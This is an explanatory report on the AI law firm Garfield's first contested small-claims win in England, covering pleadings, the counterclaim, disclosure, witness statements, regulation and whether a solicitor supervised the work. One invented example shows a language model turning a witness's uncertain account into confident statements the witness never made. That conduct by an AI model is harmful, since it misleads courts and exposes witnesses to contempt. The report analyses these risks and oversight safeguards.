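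A court can penalise either side for ignoring these steps, for example by reducing the interest a winning claimant receives. It tends to overlook minor breaches. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in the letter may face contempt of court proceedings.

Some debts fall under a more detailed code, the Pre-Action Protocol for Debt Claims. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *New pre action protocol snapshot* explains that it covers businesses, including sole traders, that claim money from an individual or a sole trader. Under the protocol, the creditor should enclose an information sheet and a reply form. The protocol does not cover a business's claim against a company, but Saunders Law's *Debt recovery pre action protocol* says the parties must still follow the general Practice Direction.

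Published reports describe the defendant only as a hospitality business, so either set of rules could have applied to Taquidir's letter. The choice between them depends on the legal status of the two parties, so it suits Garfield's fixed rules.

Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win* reports that Taquidir had tried to settle the dispute before she turned to Garfield. Garfield then wrote the letters and, according to The Lawyer Portal, also dealt with the other side's responses. If so, the business did reply, but nobody has published what it said or whether it mentioned a counterclaim at that stage. Taquidir filed her claim about four months after her first login, which was enough time for several rounds of letters.

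A single letter is sometimes enough to recover a debt. Young described a user who recovered about £7,000 after four minutes on Garfield, probably the case reported in Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery*. The user in that article, a transport consultancy called Mayer Brown, was chasing unpaid invoices, whereas Taquidir had to rely on a conversation to justify the amount she claimed.

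### The claim form and the choice of defendant

The claim form starts the court case. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 16* requires it to include each party's full name, which for a company means its full registered name. The claimant should put the particulars of claim on the same form if practicable. If she serves them separately, they need their own statement of truth.

One Essex Court confirmed that Garfield issued the proceedings. The court's bulk upload system allows only 1,080 characters for the particulars of claim on the form. One Essex Court did not say whether Garfield's particulars fitted within that limit or whether Garfield served them separately.

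Deciding whom to name as the defendant may have taken some thought. Taquidir had worked under the name of a business whose owner she knew well. If the owner made the agreement with her in the bar, the owner could have been acting either as an individual or on behalf of a company. A claim against the wrong one could fail even if the judge believed Taquidir's whole account of the conversation. A signed contract would normally name the parties, but she did not have one.

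### Why an oral agreement is harder to plead

A claimant pleads a fact by setting it out in a statement of case. A claimant with a written contract should attach a copy so the judge can read the terms. If the agreement was oral, the Ministry of Justice asks the claimant to state the contractual words and who spoke them, to whom, when and where.

In an invented example, a consultant with a written contract could plead: "By the attached contract of 1 March 2023, the defendant agreed to pay the claimant £2,500 a month. It has not paid for May or June 2024." Without a written contract, she would need to plead something like: "On the evening of 1 March 2023, at the Anchor Bar, Ms Cole, a director of the defendant, told the claimant, 'Run our hiring and we'll pay you £2,500 a month.' The claimant accepted."

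The defendant can dispute almost every detail of the second version. Ms Cole might say that she was elsewhere that evening, named a lower figure, or was only discussing a possible job. The consultant also has to remember what was said on an evening long ago, when she had no reason to think a court would ask about it.

Even an accurate memory of the words may not be enough to establish a contract. *Oral Contract Formation (Collatory Case)*, a page from the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, quotes the four basic requirements. The parties must reach an agreement, intend it to be legally binding, each give something of value, and make the terms certain and complete enough to enforce.

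The quotation comes from *Blue v Ashley*, a 2017 case that also concerned a conversation over drinks. The High Court held that a businessman who talked in a London pub about paying £15 million had not made a serious offer. Taquidir's claim is much easier to take seriously because it was for normal pay for ordinary work.

*Nil by mouth* (2021), a guide from St John's Chambers, explains that defendants often argue that an oral agreement was too uncertain to be binding, but that courts are reluctant to accept this argument about a commercial deal, especially if one side has already acted on it. This reluctance would have helped Taquidir, who by her own account worked for the business for about a year.

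Taquidir's work might also have supported a claim that the agreement was made by conduct. The rules allow this if the claimant specifies what people did, when and where. She complained only about her last two months, which suggests that the business had paid her for the earlier ones. A careful drafter could have relied on those payments in case the judge was unsure about the conversation. None of the published accounts mentions whether Garfield did so.

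The parties disputed both whether they had an agreement and what its terms were, so Taquidir had to prove that there was an agreement and that her version of the terms was right. If she had proved only that there was an agreement, the judge might still have accepted the business's version.

Mistakes in the particulars are also hard to correct later. The Ministry of Justice's rules forbid a party to contradict its earlier statements of case, and the party may need the court's permission to amend them. At the hearing, an opposing barrister can compare the particulars with what the claimant says.

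This creates a particular risk for software that drafts from casual messages. If a client types that the other person "basically said" they would pay monthly, a language model could turn this into a direct quotation. The client might approve it because it reads well, and then have to defend words she does not remember.

There is no sign that this happened to Taquidir. Li told Legal Cheek that the AI-drafted documents were "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial", and The Lawyer Portal reported that he praised the statements of case in particular. Garfield instructed him shortly before the trial, so he was probably judging papers he had not helped to write. His opinion of their quality is therefore better evidence than Young's, though he was also on the winning side. His praise does not show how closely the particulars followed Taquidir's own words, or how much she had to correct.

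### How £5,000 could become £7,000

The particulars also had to explain the sum claimed. The Lawyer Portal attributed the difference between the £5,000 debt and the £7,000 claim to interest, but gave no source, rate or period. Taquidir also put the debt at £5,000, which supports the Portal's figure for the debt but not its explanation of the other £2,000.

Simple interest is the debt multiplied by the yearly rate and the number of years. This example assumes that the debt was five years old and the rate was 8 per cent, which claimants in the county court commonly ask for.

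£5,000 × 0.08 × 5 = £2,000

The total would then be £7,000. At the same rate, one year's interest would be £400, so interest can explain the whole difference only if the debt was several years old or the rate was much higher.

A higher rate may have applied, because legislation on late commercial payments lets one business charge another 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. If the base rate were 4 per cent, the interest would be £600 a year and would reach £2,000 in three years and four months. One Essex Court said the agreement was made "some years earlier", which fits either calculation but does not show when the payments fell due.

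The £7,000 might also include court fees. The Lawyer Portal lists a £455 fee to issue a claim of this size and a £345 hearing fee, a total of £800. That would leave £1,200 of interest, or three years at 8 per cent. But One Essex Court wrote that Taquidir recovered "the sum claimed in full", so reports of a £7,000 award imply that she had claimed about that much before any separate order for fees.

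The missing contract makes even the interest harder to calculate, because interest usually runs from the date payment was due, and two people talking in a bar may never have discussed a due date.

Vioque (2026), in *AI Law Firm Wins First UK Case To Recover Freelancer's Fees*, calls the money unpaid commissions, while most other reports call it fees. The difference would matter in the particulars of claim, because a consultant who earns a monthly fee has to show that she worked those months, while one who earns commission has to show the agreed rate and each event that earned it, such as a successful hire. Taquidir spoke of two months' pay, so "fees" is probably right.

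### The defence and counterclaim

In its defence, the business disputed Taquidir's account. It also made new allegations in a counterclaim, which she had to answer as a defendant. Under *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998), a defendant can file a counterclaim with the defence without the court's permission, but needs permission to file one later.

The claimant has 14 days to file a defence to the counterclaim, after which she risks a default judgment, according to Law Gazette's *Part 20 survival guide*, an older guide for solicitors. An ordinary defendant can gain time by filing an acknowledgment of service, a form that confirms receipt of the claim, but the rules do not allow this for a counterclaim. Unrepresented people can easily get a deadline like this wrong, and tracking it is a simple task for an expert system.

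The Lawyer Portal puts the counterclaim at £1,500. If that figure is right, and leaving costs aside, Taquidir stood to receive £7,000 if her claim succeeded in full and the counterclaim failed, or £5,500 if both succeeded in full. If her claim failed and the counterclaim succeeded in full, she would have owed the business £1,500. Abandoning her own claim would not have ended the counterclaim.

Taquidir told Computer Weekly that the business brought the counterclaim to intimidate her. The judge dismissed it, but the dismissal does not show that it was a bluff. The business's reply to the letter before claim would be useful evidence, since a grievance it raised only after she sued would look more tactical than one it had raised from the start.

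Answering a counterclaim takes more than a general statement of disagreement. PastPaperHero's *Responding to a claim*, a revision guide for law students, lists the parts of a proper defence as admissions, denials, non-admissions and any positive case. A non-admission leaves the other side to prove a point, usually because the person answering does not know whether it is true. A positive case is that person's own version of events.

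Suppose, as an invented example, that a restaurant accuses a consultant of leaving before she had filled two jobs, and claims the £1,500 it paid a recruitment agency to fill them. She could answer in several ways:

- she never agreed to fill those jobs;
- she did agree, but the restaurant stopped paying her first;
- she found suitable candidates and the restaurant rejected them;
- she does not know what the agency charged, so the restaurant must prove it.

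She can use more than one of these answers, but they must be consistent with each other and with her particulars. If she has pleaded that her work covered all the restaurant's hiring, she will struggle to argue that these two jobs were not her responsibility. Someone has to question her about what happened, notice the conflict and decide which points to admit. Fixed rules can make sure she answers every paragraph, but what she says in each answer depends on the facts and on judgment.

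If the business counterclaimed for breach of the agreement, it had a similar problem, because it was relying on a contract whose existence it disputed. Lawyers can handle this by arguing in the alternative that there was no agreement but that, if there was one, the claimant broke it. The grounds of the counterclaim are not public, so it may have had nothing to do with the agreement.

Young told Legal Futures that Taquidir used Garfield to "analyse and respond to" the counterclaim. Slaughter and May wrote that the platform also responded to the defence, which may mean that it drafted a reply, the document in which a claimant answers the defence. Bar and Bench wrote that Garfield prepared the responsive filings, and the Law Gazette wrote that the client challenged the counterclaim "through" Garfield.

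It is unclear from these descriptions who chose the arguments. Garfield's analysis could have been a summary of the business's allegations, a set of questions for Taquidir, or an assessment of where the counterclaim was weak. An assessment would be the most impressive, because it is closest to the judgment people pay a solicitor for. The firm has not published an example of the analysis or described how the software produces it.

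The dismissal of the counterclaim is only modest evidence that Garfield drafted the reply well. The reply was evidently good enough to keep the counterclaim in dispute until the hearing. But the business had to prove its own allegations, and the judge may have dismissed the counterclaim because the business's evidence was poor.

### The directions questionnaire and mediation

The directions questionnaire is the most form-like of these documents, and completing most of it probably required little legal judgment. Legal Futures reported that Taquidir used Garfield to draft it, while Slaughter and May wrote more cautiously that the platform assisted with it.

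The question about witnesses did require a decision. Taquidir eventually relied on four witness statements, and the number of witnesses affects how much time the court must set aside for the hearing. Nobody has said whether she chose the witnesses herself or Garfield suggested them.

Once both sides had filed their questionnaires, the case should have gone to compulsory telephone mediation, according to Forbes Solicitors' *Small claims mediation is now compulsory* (2024). Under the Ministry of Justice's rules for the scheme, a party who misses the appointment should explain why in the documents it sends before the hearing. Turning down an offer does not by itself count as unreasonable behaviour.

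It is not known whether Taquidir's case had a mediation session. The failed settlement attempts that Solicitors Journal mentioned came before she used Garfield, so they cannot have been the court's mediation session. The case went to trial, so the parties did not settle the whole dispute, but a session may have been unsuccessful, one side may have failed to attend, or the court may never have arranged one.

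## Disclosure, witness statements and the trial bundle

If a small claim does not settle, each side must send its evidence to the court and the other side before the hearing. One Essex Court said Garfield dealt with disclosure and produced the witness statements and the trial bundle. The four witness statements were probably the most important of these, because the case depended on what people remembered of a conversation.

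### Disclosure

Bar and Bench wrote that Garfield prepared "disclosure filings", while Computer Weekly called this work "document production". To a lawyer, both phrases suggest the process used in larger cases, where each party searches its records, lists the relevant documents and lets the other side inspect them. The Ministry of Justice warns people preparing for such cases that searching old emails may take a long time.

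Disclosure in Taquidir's case was probably simpler. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 27* excludes small claims from the general disclosure rules in Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules. Under the standard direction, the two sides would have had until the end of April to exchange copies of the documents they relied on. According to the Ministry of Justice, the copies should include the letter making the claim and the reply to it, and the parties must bring the originals to the hearing.

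A judge can order more than this. A sample order in Citizens Advice's *Directions* puts a claim on the small claims track but still requires both parties to give standard disclosure by list. The judge in Taquidir's case may have made a similar order, but the directions are not public.

If the standard direction applied, Garfield had to help Taquidir choose her documents, send them on time and deal with whatever the business sent back. She had no written contract, which is the first item on the court's checklist for contract disputes, so she would have needed indirect evidence, such as a message sent the day after the conversation or a bank record of an earlier monthly payment. None of the published accounts lists the documents she used.

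The lighter rules may also have made her case harder to prove. Without a special order, the business did not have to hand over documents that helped her, such as an internal email mentioning her fee, so she had to rely on her own records and witnesses.

The use of AI for disclosure is well established, according to *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a paper by the Civil Justice Council, which advises judges and rule-makers on the civil courts. The council traced judicial acceptance of software-assisted document review to a 2016 case, *Pyrrho Investments v MWB*. It knew of no dispute over AI in disclosure that had needed a court's intervention, and saw no pressing reason to make parties declare its use. However, it noted that people check much less of the work once they have tested the software.

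That concern applies mainly to cases with thousands of documents. A freelancer's claim for two months' pay probably involved few enough documents for one person to read them all.

### The trial bundle

The standard directions require copies of documents and do not mention a bundle, but a three-hour hearing with several witnesses and two barristers would be hard to run from loose papers. A bundle usually contains the statements of case, court orders, letters, witness statements and supporting documents, with an index at the front and continuous page numbers. The numbering lets everyone turn to the same page when a barrister asks a witness about an invoice.

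Much of this work can be done by fixed rules, so a program can number 200 pages, build the index and remind the client of the deadline more reliably than a tired person can.

Deciding what goes in the bundle is harder. An email without its reply can mislead the judge, and ten copies of the same email chain can hide the important message. A language model could help sort the documents, but it might miss the importance of a short text message such as "same as last month?", which could show that the parties had a regular arrangement. None of the published accounts explains how Garfield chose the contents or how much Taquidir changed them.

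Under the standard directions, a party who fails to comply, for example by making mistakes in the bundle, may have to pay costs, and the court may postpone the hearing. A judge can also give a special direction that allows the court to disregard a late document or a witness's evidence.

The bundle was probably also how Li learned the case, since Garfield instructed him only shortly before the trial. If he received it after the deadline for sending documents, he would have had little chance to add evidence, and his arguments would have depended heavily on what Garfield and Taquidir had already collected.

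### The four witness statements

Young told Legal Futures that Taquidir used Garfield to write four witness statements. Nobody has published the statements, named the witnesses or explained how the software took their accounts.

Taquidir was almost certainly one of the witnesses, because the claim rested on her account of the agreement. The others could have been people who were in the bar, people who saw her work, or someone she told about the terms at the time. There may have been fewer than four witnesses, since one person can give more than one statement, and Taquidir might have made a second to answer the counterclaim. The "numerous witnesses" in Young's LinkedIn post may include the other side's.

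Small claims do not always need witness statements. The judge decides whether to order them after considering, among other things, the sum at stake, the nature of the dispute, whether the parties have lawyers, and the need to avoid undue formality and cost. A disputed conversation is a good reason to order statements, even when the sum is small. The court's usual order requires a signed statement from every witness, including the parties and anyone who will not attend the hearing.

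How Garfield took the witnesses' accounts matters because its founders have described a process built around one client who types messages and uploads documents. Taquidir's witnesses may have used the software themselves, sent her their own drafts, or told her what they remembered so that she could type it in. If she typed it in, Garfield would have started from the claimant's version of another person's memory.

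A solicitor can avoid this problem by interviewing each witness separately. Software could do something similar by giving each witness a private questionnaire. It would also need to keep the accounts apart when drafting, because a model that could see all four might use the same phrases in each. The opposing barrister could then suggest that the witnesses had agreed on a story. There is no evidence that this happened in Taquidir's case.

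### Why statements matter more without a written contract

When a contract is oral, the witnesses' memories may be the only direct evidence of its terms. The judge has to compare each account with the other witnesses' accounts, the documents and the particulars of claim.

Honest witnesses can still be wrong. In November 2026 the legal blog Civil Litigation Brief reported a case that rested largely on witnesses' memories of meetings two years earlier. The judge accepted that the claimant's witnesses now believed their account, but treated it with caution. The judge found it "unsurprising" that they had settled on a conclusion that suited the claimant's commercial interests.

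The conversation in Kensington had also taken place some years before the trial. Both Taquidir and the business had a financial interest in remembering it in their own favour, so witnesses on either side could have been sincere but mistaken.

### An invented example: from message to statement

The earlier invented example of an oral agreement involved a consultant who said that Ms Cole offered her £2,500 a month at the Anchor Bar on 1 March 2023. Suppose the consultant's friend Sam was there too, and types this into a drafting program:

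> I was there for some of it. March I think. Ms Cole said something like they'd sort her out every month, two and a half maybe? It was really loud and I went to get drinks.

A language model that can also see the particulars of claim might turn this into:

> On the evening of 1 March 2023, I was at the Anchor Bar when Ms Cole offered the claimant £2,500 a month to run the company's hiring. The claimant accepted. I remember the conversation clearly.

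The new version reads well and helps the consultant, but much of it did not come from Sam. Sam was unsure of the date and the amount, and did not mention any acceptance. The model also removed the noise and the trip to get drinks, which a judge would want to consider when deciding how much Sam could have heard. Sam might sign anyway, because the draft looks professional and matches what the consultant has said since.

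The polished version could also damage a good claim. The business's barrister might ask Sam whether the bar was noisy and whether Sam was at the table the whole time. If Sam then admits to leaving the table, the judge may doubt everything in the statement, including what Sam did hear.

A more careful draft would correct the style and keep the doubts:

> I was at the Anchor Bar for part of the conversation. I think it was in March. Ms Cole said something like they would sort the claimant out every month. She may have said "two and a half", but I am not sure. It was very loud, and I went to get drinks.

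This is weaker evidence on paper, but Sam could defend it under questioning. A language model could produce either version, depending on its instructions and which other documents it is given. A simple precaution would be to draft each statement from that witness's account alone, then ask the witness about anything missing instead of filling it in from the particulars.

### Which rules apply to small claims

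The main rules on keeping witness statements in the witness's own words were written for larger cases. The Civil Justice Council's consultation paper describes two of them, Practice Directions 32 and 57AC. Part 27 determines how far these and other evidence rules apply to small claims.

| Rule | What it requires or allows | Does it apply to a small claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice Direction 32, paragraph 18 | A statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable | Apparently not by default, because Part 27 excludes nearly all of Part 32 |
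| Practice Direction 57AC | Stricter rules on own words, a ban on leading questions, and a certificate from any lawyer who helped | No, because it covers trials in the Business and Property Courts, which hear specialist commercial cases |
| Part 22 | The witness signs a statement of truth, confirming a belief that the facts are true | Yes, because Part 27 does not exclude it |
| Rule 32.1 | The court may control what evidence it receives | Yes, as an exception to the exclusion of Part 32 |
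| Special direction in Practice Direction 27A | Every witness provides a signed statement | Only if the judge orders it |

Similarly, the law firm CMS wrote in its commentary on Garfield's win that the format of witness statements is "much less strict" on the small claims track. The difference could matter if Garfield expands to the fast track, where Part 32 applies. The White Book, a standard guide to the civil rules, says that the emphasis on a witness's own words "generally appears to preclude any use of generative AI" in drafting statements.

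Although the rules for small claims are less formal, a judge can still give a doubtful statement little weight or use the power to control evidence to exclude it. The standard statement of truth includes a warning that anyone who signs it without an honest belief in the facts may face proceedings for contempt of court.

### Godwin v Godwin and the missing drafts

A High Court case from April 2026 shows that using AI can make a judge doubt a witness statement even without proof that AI changed the evidence. *Godwin v Godwin* was a dispute between two brothers about how to lay their father's body to rest. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements*, both brothers represented themselves, and the court had ordered them to follow Part 32 and Practice Direction 57AC.

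CMS explained that the defendant and his former wife had disclosed using a "digital assistant" to help with grammar, spelling and presentation. The assistant turned out to be ChatGPT. Both witnesses insisted that they had written their own first drafts and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

But neither witness gave the court a first draft. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* pointed out that this made it difficult to test what the tool had changed. The judge could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase "digital assistant". He also saw no good reason for the witnesses to have used it, since Word could check their spelling and grammar. He decided to treat their evidence cautiously.

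*Godwin* was not a small claim, so its stricter rules would not normally have applied to Taquidir. Its practical lesson is still relevant, because any judge who suspects that software has changed a statement will want to know what the witness originally wrote. Garfield may be better able to show this than a ChatGPT user if it stores each witness's original messages alongside the drafts, but the firm has not said whether it does.

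### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

The Civil Justice Council set up a working group to consider whether lawyers' use of AI in court documents needed new rules. The group, led by the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, published its interim report on 17 February 2026 (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). The interim report did not cover people who represent themselves.

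The group named Garfield as a firm that could be called an AI law firm and that used its platform to produce "simple documents", including particulars of claim. It did not discuss witness statements by Garfield. It proposed no new rules for statements of case, as long as each document gave the name of the lawyer taking responsibility for it.

It was much stricter about witness statements for trial. Under the proposal, lawyers could use AI to transcribe a witness's words, but would have to declare that AI had not generated the content or altered, embellished, strengthened, diluted or rephrased the evidence. Even the careful version of Sam's statement would probably have failed this test, because the model rephrased his message.

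The consultation closed in April, a month before Taquidir's hearing. In July the working group reported broad agreement about lawyers' own documents but differing views on witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026). The Law Society and the Bar Council, the main professional bodies for solicitors and barristers, both supported a declaration. CMS reported that the Law Society also wanted the courts to issue guidance against AI-produced witness statements before any rule changed.

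The final report, published in October, kept the declaration but changed its wording. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), witnesses of fact, who describe what happened rather than give an expert opinion, would declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Lawyers who sign their own statements would need to make the declaration only if they were giving evidence as witnesses of fact.

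The working group said it was concerned with the result of using AI, whichever tool a witness used. It rejected a general requirement for lawyers to identify their AI tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The focus on results may allow software that corrects grammar without changing the meaning, which the interim proposal against rephrasing seemed to exclude.

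These are still recommendations, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the court rules, would have to draft a practice direction to put them into effect. In November, lawyers were already unsure what would count as "influencing" a statement because the word might cover even routine preparation and research, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*.

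It is also uncertain whether the declaration would apply to small claims. The interim proposal would have amended Part 32, most of which does not apply to small claims, but the committee could write a new practice direction that covers every track. If it did, witnesses whose statements were prepared with Garfield could sign the declaration only if the software had recorded and tidied their accounts without influencing the substance. The report that Taquidir used Garfield to "write" her statements does not show whether they would have met that test.

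### Should AI draft evidence at all?

The argument for restriction is that a language model can change evidence without anyone noticing. It tends to produce confident, complete sentences, while real memories are often patchy. The Bar Council warned that witnesses using AI "could reach conclusions they might not have come up with themselves".

An extreme example reached the Court of Appeal in September 2026 in the criminal case *R v Gibson*. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, described how a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the most impactful statement possible, one that would make a judge weep and help to secure the highest sentence. The court called this use of AI "deplorable". It also found that the statement had not increased the sentence, because the sentencing judge had relied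 only on a few facts that the victim had given in her interview.

The barristers Dolan and Hill argued that the real wrong was the officer's attempt to influence the court and that AI was only the means. No rule requires witnesses to type their own statements. Police officers write them from what witnesses say, and lawyers often help draft them and may suggest relevant facts that a witness has left out. In Dolan and Hill's view, a statement should accurately record the witness's own uninfluenced account, whoever drafts it, and the witness should read it, or hear it read aloud, before signing.

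Supporters of AI drafting can therefore ask why software should face stricter rules than a solicitor. A person who writes poorly or in a second language may give a clearer and more accurate account with help. Lady Carr, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that many judges found AI-assisted submissions from unrepresented people easier to digest. She was talking about arguments, though, and a judge may be unable to check a witness's memory the way they can check a legal argument against the law.

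Lawyers have long drafted witness statements, and not always well. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), a judge criticised a statement full of legal argument and commentary and ordered the improper parts struck out. The business courts now have rules against leading questions because lawyers, too, can put words into a witness's mouth. This history supports judging human and AI drafting by the same standard, though that standard could be strict.

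The other main reply is that cross-examination exposes statements that witnesses cannot support. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reported that the working group thought many of the worries were not new to AI, and that it was considering whether existing checks such as cross-examination were enough.

A Court of Appeal ruling in a rape case gives this reply some support. The main prosecution witness had used AI to practise answering questions, and the trial judge stopped the case. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because the jury could see the AI material and take it into account, but it said courts should firmly discourage witnesses from preparing this way.

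But the witness in that case had given a recorded interview long before using AI, so the jury had an account unaffected by AI for comparison. The High Court had no such account in *Godwin*. On the small claims track, cross-examination is also a less dependable check, because the judge can limit it and many parties have no lawyer to do it for them.

A judge can already decide a small claim on the papers, without a hearing, if every party agrees. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2026) consulted on changes to the rules for these decisions. If more claims were decided this way, more witnesses would never be questioned about their statements, so accurate drafting would matter more.

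An opposing barrister questioned Taquidir's witnesses, and the judge still found in her favour. That is some evidence that the important parts of their statements were sound. Establishing whose words the statements used would still require comparing the signed versions with what each witness first told Garfield.

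## Whether a lawyer supervised the work

According to two news reports, no lawyer oversaw the preparation of Taquidir's case. In *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, Robbie (2026) wrote that Garfield had won "without a single lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work". Owens wrote that Garfield had prepared every document "without any human lawyer involvement". Neither writer attributed the statement to Young or anyone else.

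Supervision can mean that a solicitor reads each document before it goes out, monitors the system and reads only a sample, or takes legal responsibility for the work without reading any of it.

The press claim is wrong if it means that no lawyer was responsible for Garfield's work, because Young was. It is probably also wrong if it means that the work was not monitored, because the SRA said when it licensed the firm that monitoring was in place. But nobody has said publicly whether a solicitor read Taquidir's particulars of claim or witness statements before the other side received them.

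Owens's wording is too strong in any case. Young told Legal Futures that he had personally helped Taquidir find a barrister, so a solicitor had some involvement before the trial.

### What the SRA asked for

Before licensing Garfield, the Solicitors Regulation Authority asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect client confidentiality and avoid conflicts of interest. In its announcement, the regulator said that clients would approve every step, named solicitors would be responsible for all outputs, and the firm would have supervision and monitoring processes, including "greater oversight of claims in the initial launch phase". The firm also had to carry insurance.

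The phrase about the launch phase implies that oversight would later decrease. The SRA's announcement did not specify how long that phase would last or what share of documents a solicitor had to read. Garfield could therefore have complied with the announcement even if a solicitor did not read all of Taquidir's documents.

According to the Law Gazette, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) approved Garfield on condition that it obtain client approval and not propose case law. However, the SRA's register lists only general conditions for Garfield, none of them about AI. The restrictions may be commitments that Garfield made during its application. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether they are still in force, as they could by looking up a licence condition.

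Client approval also cannot replace supervision by a lawyer, because an HR consultant was unlikely to notice if a document left out something the court needed.

The regulator kept in contact with the firm after licensing it. Young told the American Arbitration Association in August 2025 that Garfield met the SRA every quarter, and Long said the firm produced reports on how users moved through the system. These meetings and reports could reveal a general problem, such as many users getting stuck at the same stage, but they would probably not catch a mistake in one client's witness statement.

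### Young's responsibility for the work

Young is Garfield's compliance officer for legal practice, which means he must make sure the firm follows its professional rules. He told the American Arbitration Association that this role made him accountable to the regulator and the judiciary for how Garfield works. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's register lists him as "head of legal practice", its title for the same job, and as head of finance and administration.

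One person often holds both posts in a small firm. At Garfield, that person is Young, who also runs the company and helped to design the software. He knows the system unusually well, but he is less independent of it than an outside reviewer would be.

A Legal IT Insider commentary pointed out that the SRA had regulated a law firm led by a human, not the AI product itself. It said Young would be "on the hook" if the firm failed. Crispin Passmore, who used to lead regulatory reform at the SRA, told the site that the regulator has no power under current law to authorise AI to give legal advice. He added that clients contract with people or companies, and that AI is neither.

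Robbie's claim therefore cannot mean that Garfield operated without a responsible solicitor. Being responsible gave that solicitor a strong reason to check the documents, and clients can claim against the firm's insurance if he missed a mistake.

### Young's statements about checking

Young's public statements about how he checked documents come mostly from Garfield's first months.

- **May 2025:** Young told The Geek in Review that he was "checking everything" for the time being. The Law Gazette also reported that he was personally checking all outputs, and that this would not be viable if the system took off. He told Legal Futures that he was tracking live claims and "watching all the documents". In the same month, Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the ‘1st AI-Driven Law Firm’ A Big Deal?* (2025) described Garfield as having "lawyers in the loop".
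- **August 2025:** Jen Leonard, a host of the American Arbitration Association's podcast, introduced Young as the named solicitor who reviews all the platform's outputs. The description was hers and not his.
- **June 2026:** Young gave Legal Futures his fullest account of Taquidir's case. He listed the documents she had used Garfield to produce, but did not say who at the firm had checked them.

None of these accounts says when full review ended, or whether it has ended, so the question remains open.

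Taquidir first used Garfield in July 2025. If Leonard's description was accurate, Young probably saw her early letters. The claim followed in November, and the witness statements and the response to the counterclaim came later. The evidence of checking is therefore weakest for the documents that mattered most at the hearing.

It is also unclear when Young checked the documents. "Watching" them could mean reading them before Garfield sent them, in time to stop a mistake from reaching the other side, or looking at them afterwards.

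The number of claims would not have made full review impossible. Garfield told Legal Futures that users had started more than 600 claims in a little over a year, or about two per working day. Each claim can involve several documents, but many are short letters. Young may also have had help, since Legal Futures reported in May 2025 that the team of about 15 included four solicitors and a barrister. The Law Gazette reported that month that the company had five employees, so the larger figure may include part-time staff or advisers.

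Young's plans for reducing the checks also suggest that someone looked at Taquidir's later papers. He told The Geek in Review that he would eventually concentrate on the riskiest parts of the work, such as defended claims. Taquidir's claim was later defended, so a solicitor should have paid close attention to it from then on, under either full review or Young's planned approach. This is the best indirect evidence of supervision, but it is only a plan from a year before the hearing.

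The particulars of claim, which are not public, might offer another clue. Either the client or her legal representative can sign their statement of truth, and a solicitor's signature would make it much harder to maintain that no lawyer was involved.

Young told Legal Futures that he was watching all the documents. But he may have contributed to the press claim by saying in the same interview that some customers of the law firms using Garfield would prefer "a human overseen solution rather than a pure AI solution". A reporter could reasonably conclude from this remark that people who used Garfield directly, as Taquidir did, received no human oversight.

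### Why Garfield needed a licence

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves the conduct of litigation, and Young told The Geek in Review that he decided early on that Garfield would do this work. He first asked senior judges whether they supported the idea in principle, then approached the SRA, which had to decide whether Garfield's work fell within its powers. Young said that neither Parliament nor earlier cases had made the boundary clear, but that enough of Garfield's work was plainly regulated.

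Taquidir could have filed her claim herself, but she could not have delegated it to an unlicensed company. The Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), an official summary of its *Mazur* ruling, explains that people who represent themselves have no right to delegate the conduct of their case to an unauthorised third party. Anyone who takes on responsibility for conducting a case without authorisation may commit a criminal offence and a contempt of court. A postal worker who delivers a claim form commits neither, because the task is purely mechanical.

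The summary also gives some guidance on which tasks count. The table applies it to the work in Taquidir's case.

| Task | Is it conducting litigation? |
|---|---|
| Sending the letter before claim | Probably not, because it comes before the court case |
| Writing to the other side | Probably not |
| Issuing the claim | Yes |
| Serving statements of case | Yes, because service is a formal step |
| Gathering evidence from witnesses | Probably not |
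| Instructing a barrister | Probably not |
| Preparing the directions questionnaire and trial bundle | Unclear |

The "probably not" answers are tentative because the parties in *Mazur* broadly agreed on them and the court did not hear full argument. The two "unclear" tasks might come under the "prosecution" of proceedings, a part of the legal definition that the court left unresolved.

Garfield needed its licence to issue Taquidir's claim, but perhaps not to help with her witness statements, which needed more care. Once a firm has a licence, its solicitors owe professional duties in all their work for a client. A client of a regulated firm is therefore better protected than someone who hires an unregulated company for only the parts that don't require a licence.

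### The Mazur litigation

*Mazur* began as a dispute about how much litigation work a law firm could give to an employee who was not authorised to conduct litigation. In September 2025, Mr Justice Sheldon held in the High Court that such an employee could support a solicitor conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision. The SRA and the Law Society had both argued for this distinction. The decision put a common practice in doubt, because many firms relied on experienced but unauthorised staff to run cases.

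The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), a professional body for another group of lawyers, appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal rejected Sheldon's distinction. The court noted that solicitors had delegated work to unqualified staff for well over a century, and held that the 2007 Act was not meant to stop the practice.

The court's reasoning depends on the phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation". The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and to "carry on" those tasks means to direct, control and take responsibility for them. An unauthorised employee may therefore do any of the tasks on behalf of an authorised person, who is still the one carrying on the litigation and must supervise the employee properly.

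The amount of supervision required depends on the work. The Court of Appeal said some tasks would need a lawyer's prior approval. For routine work, it might be enough to meet regularly with the employee and read a sample of their work. The court left the details to the regulators.

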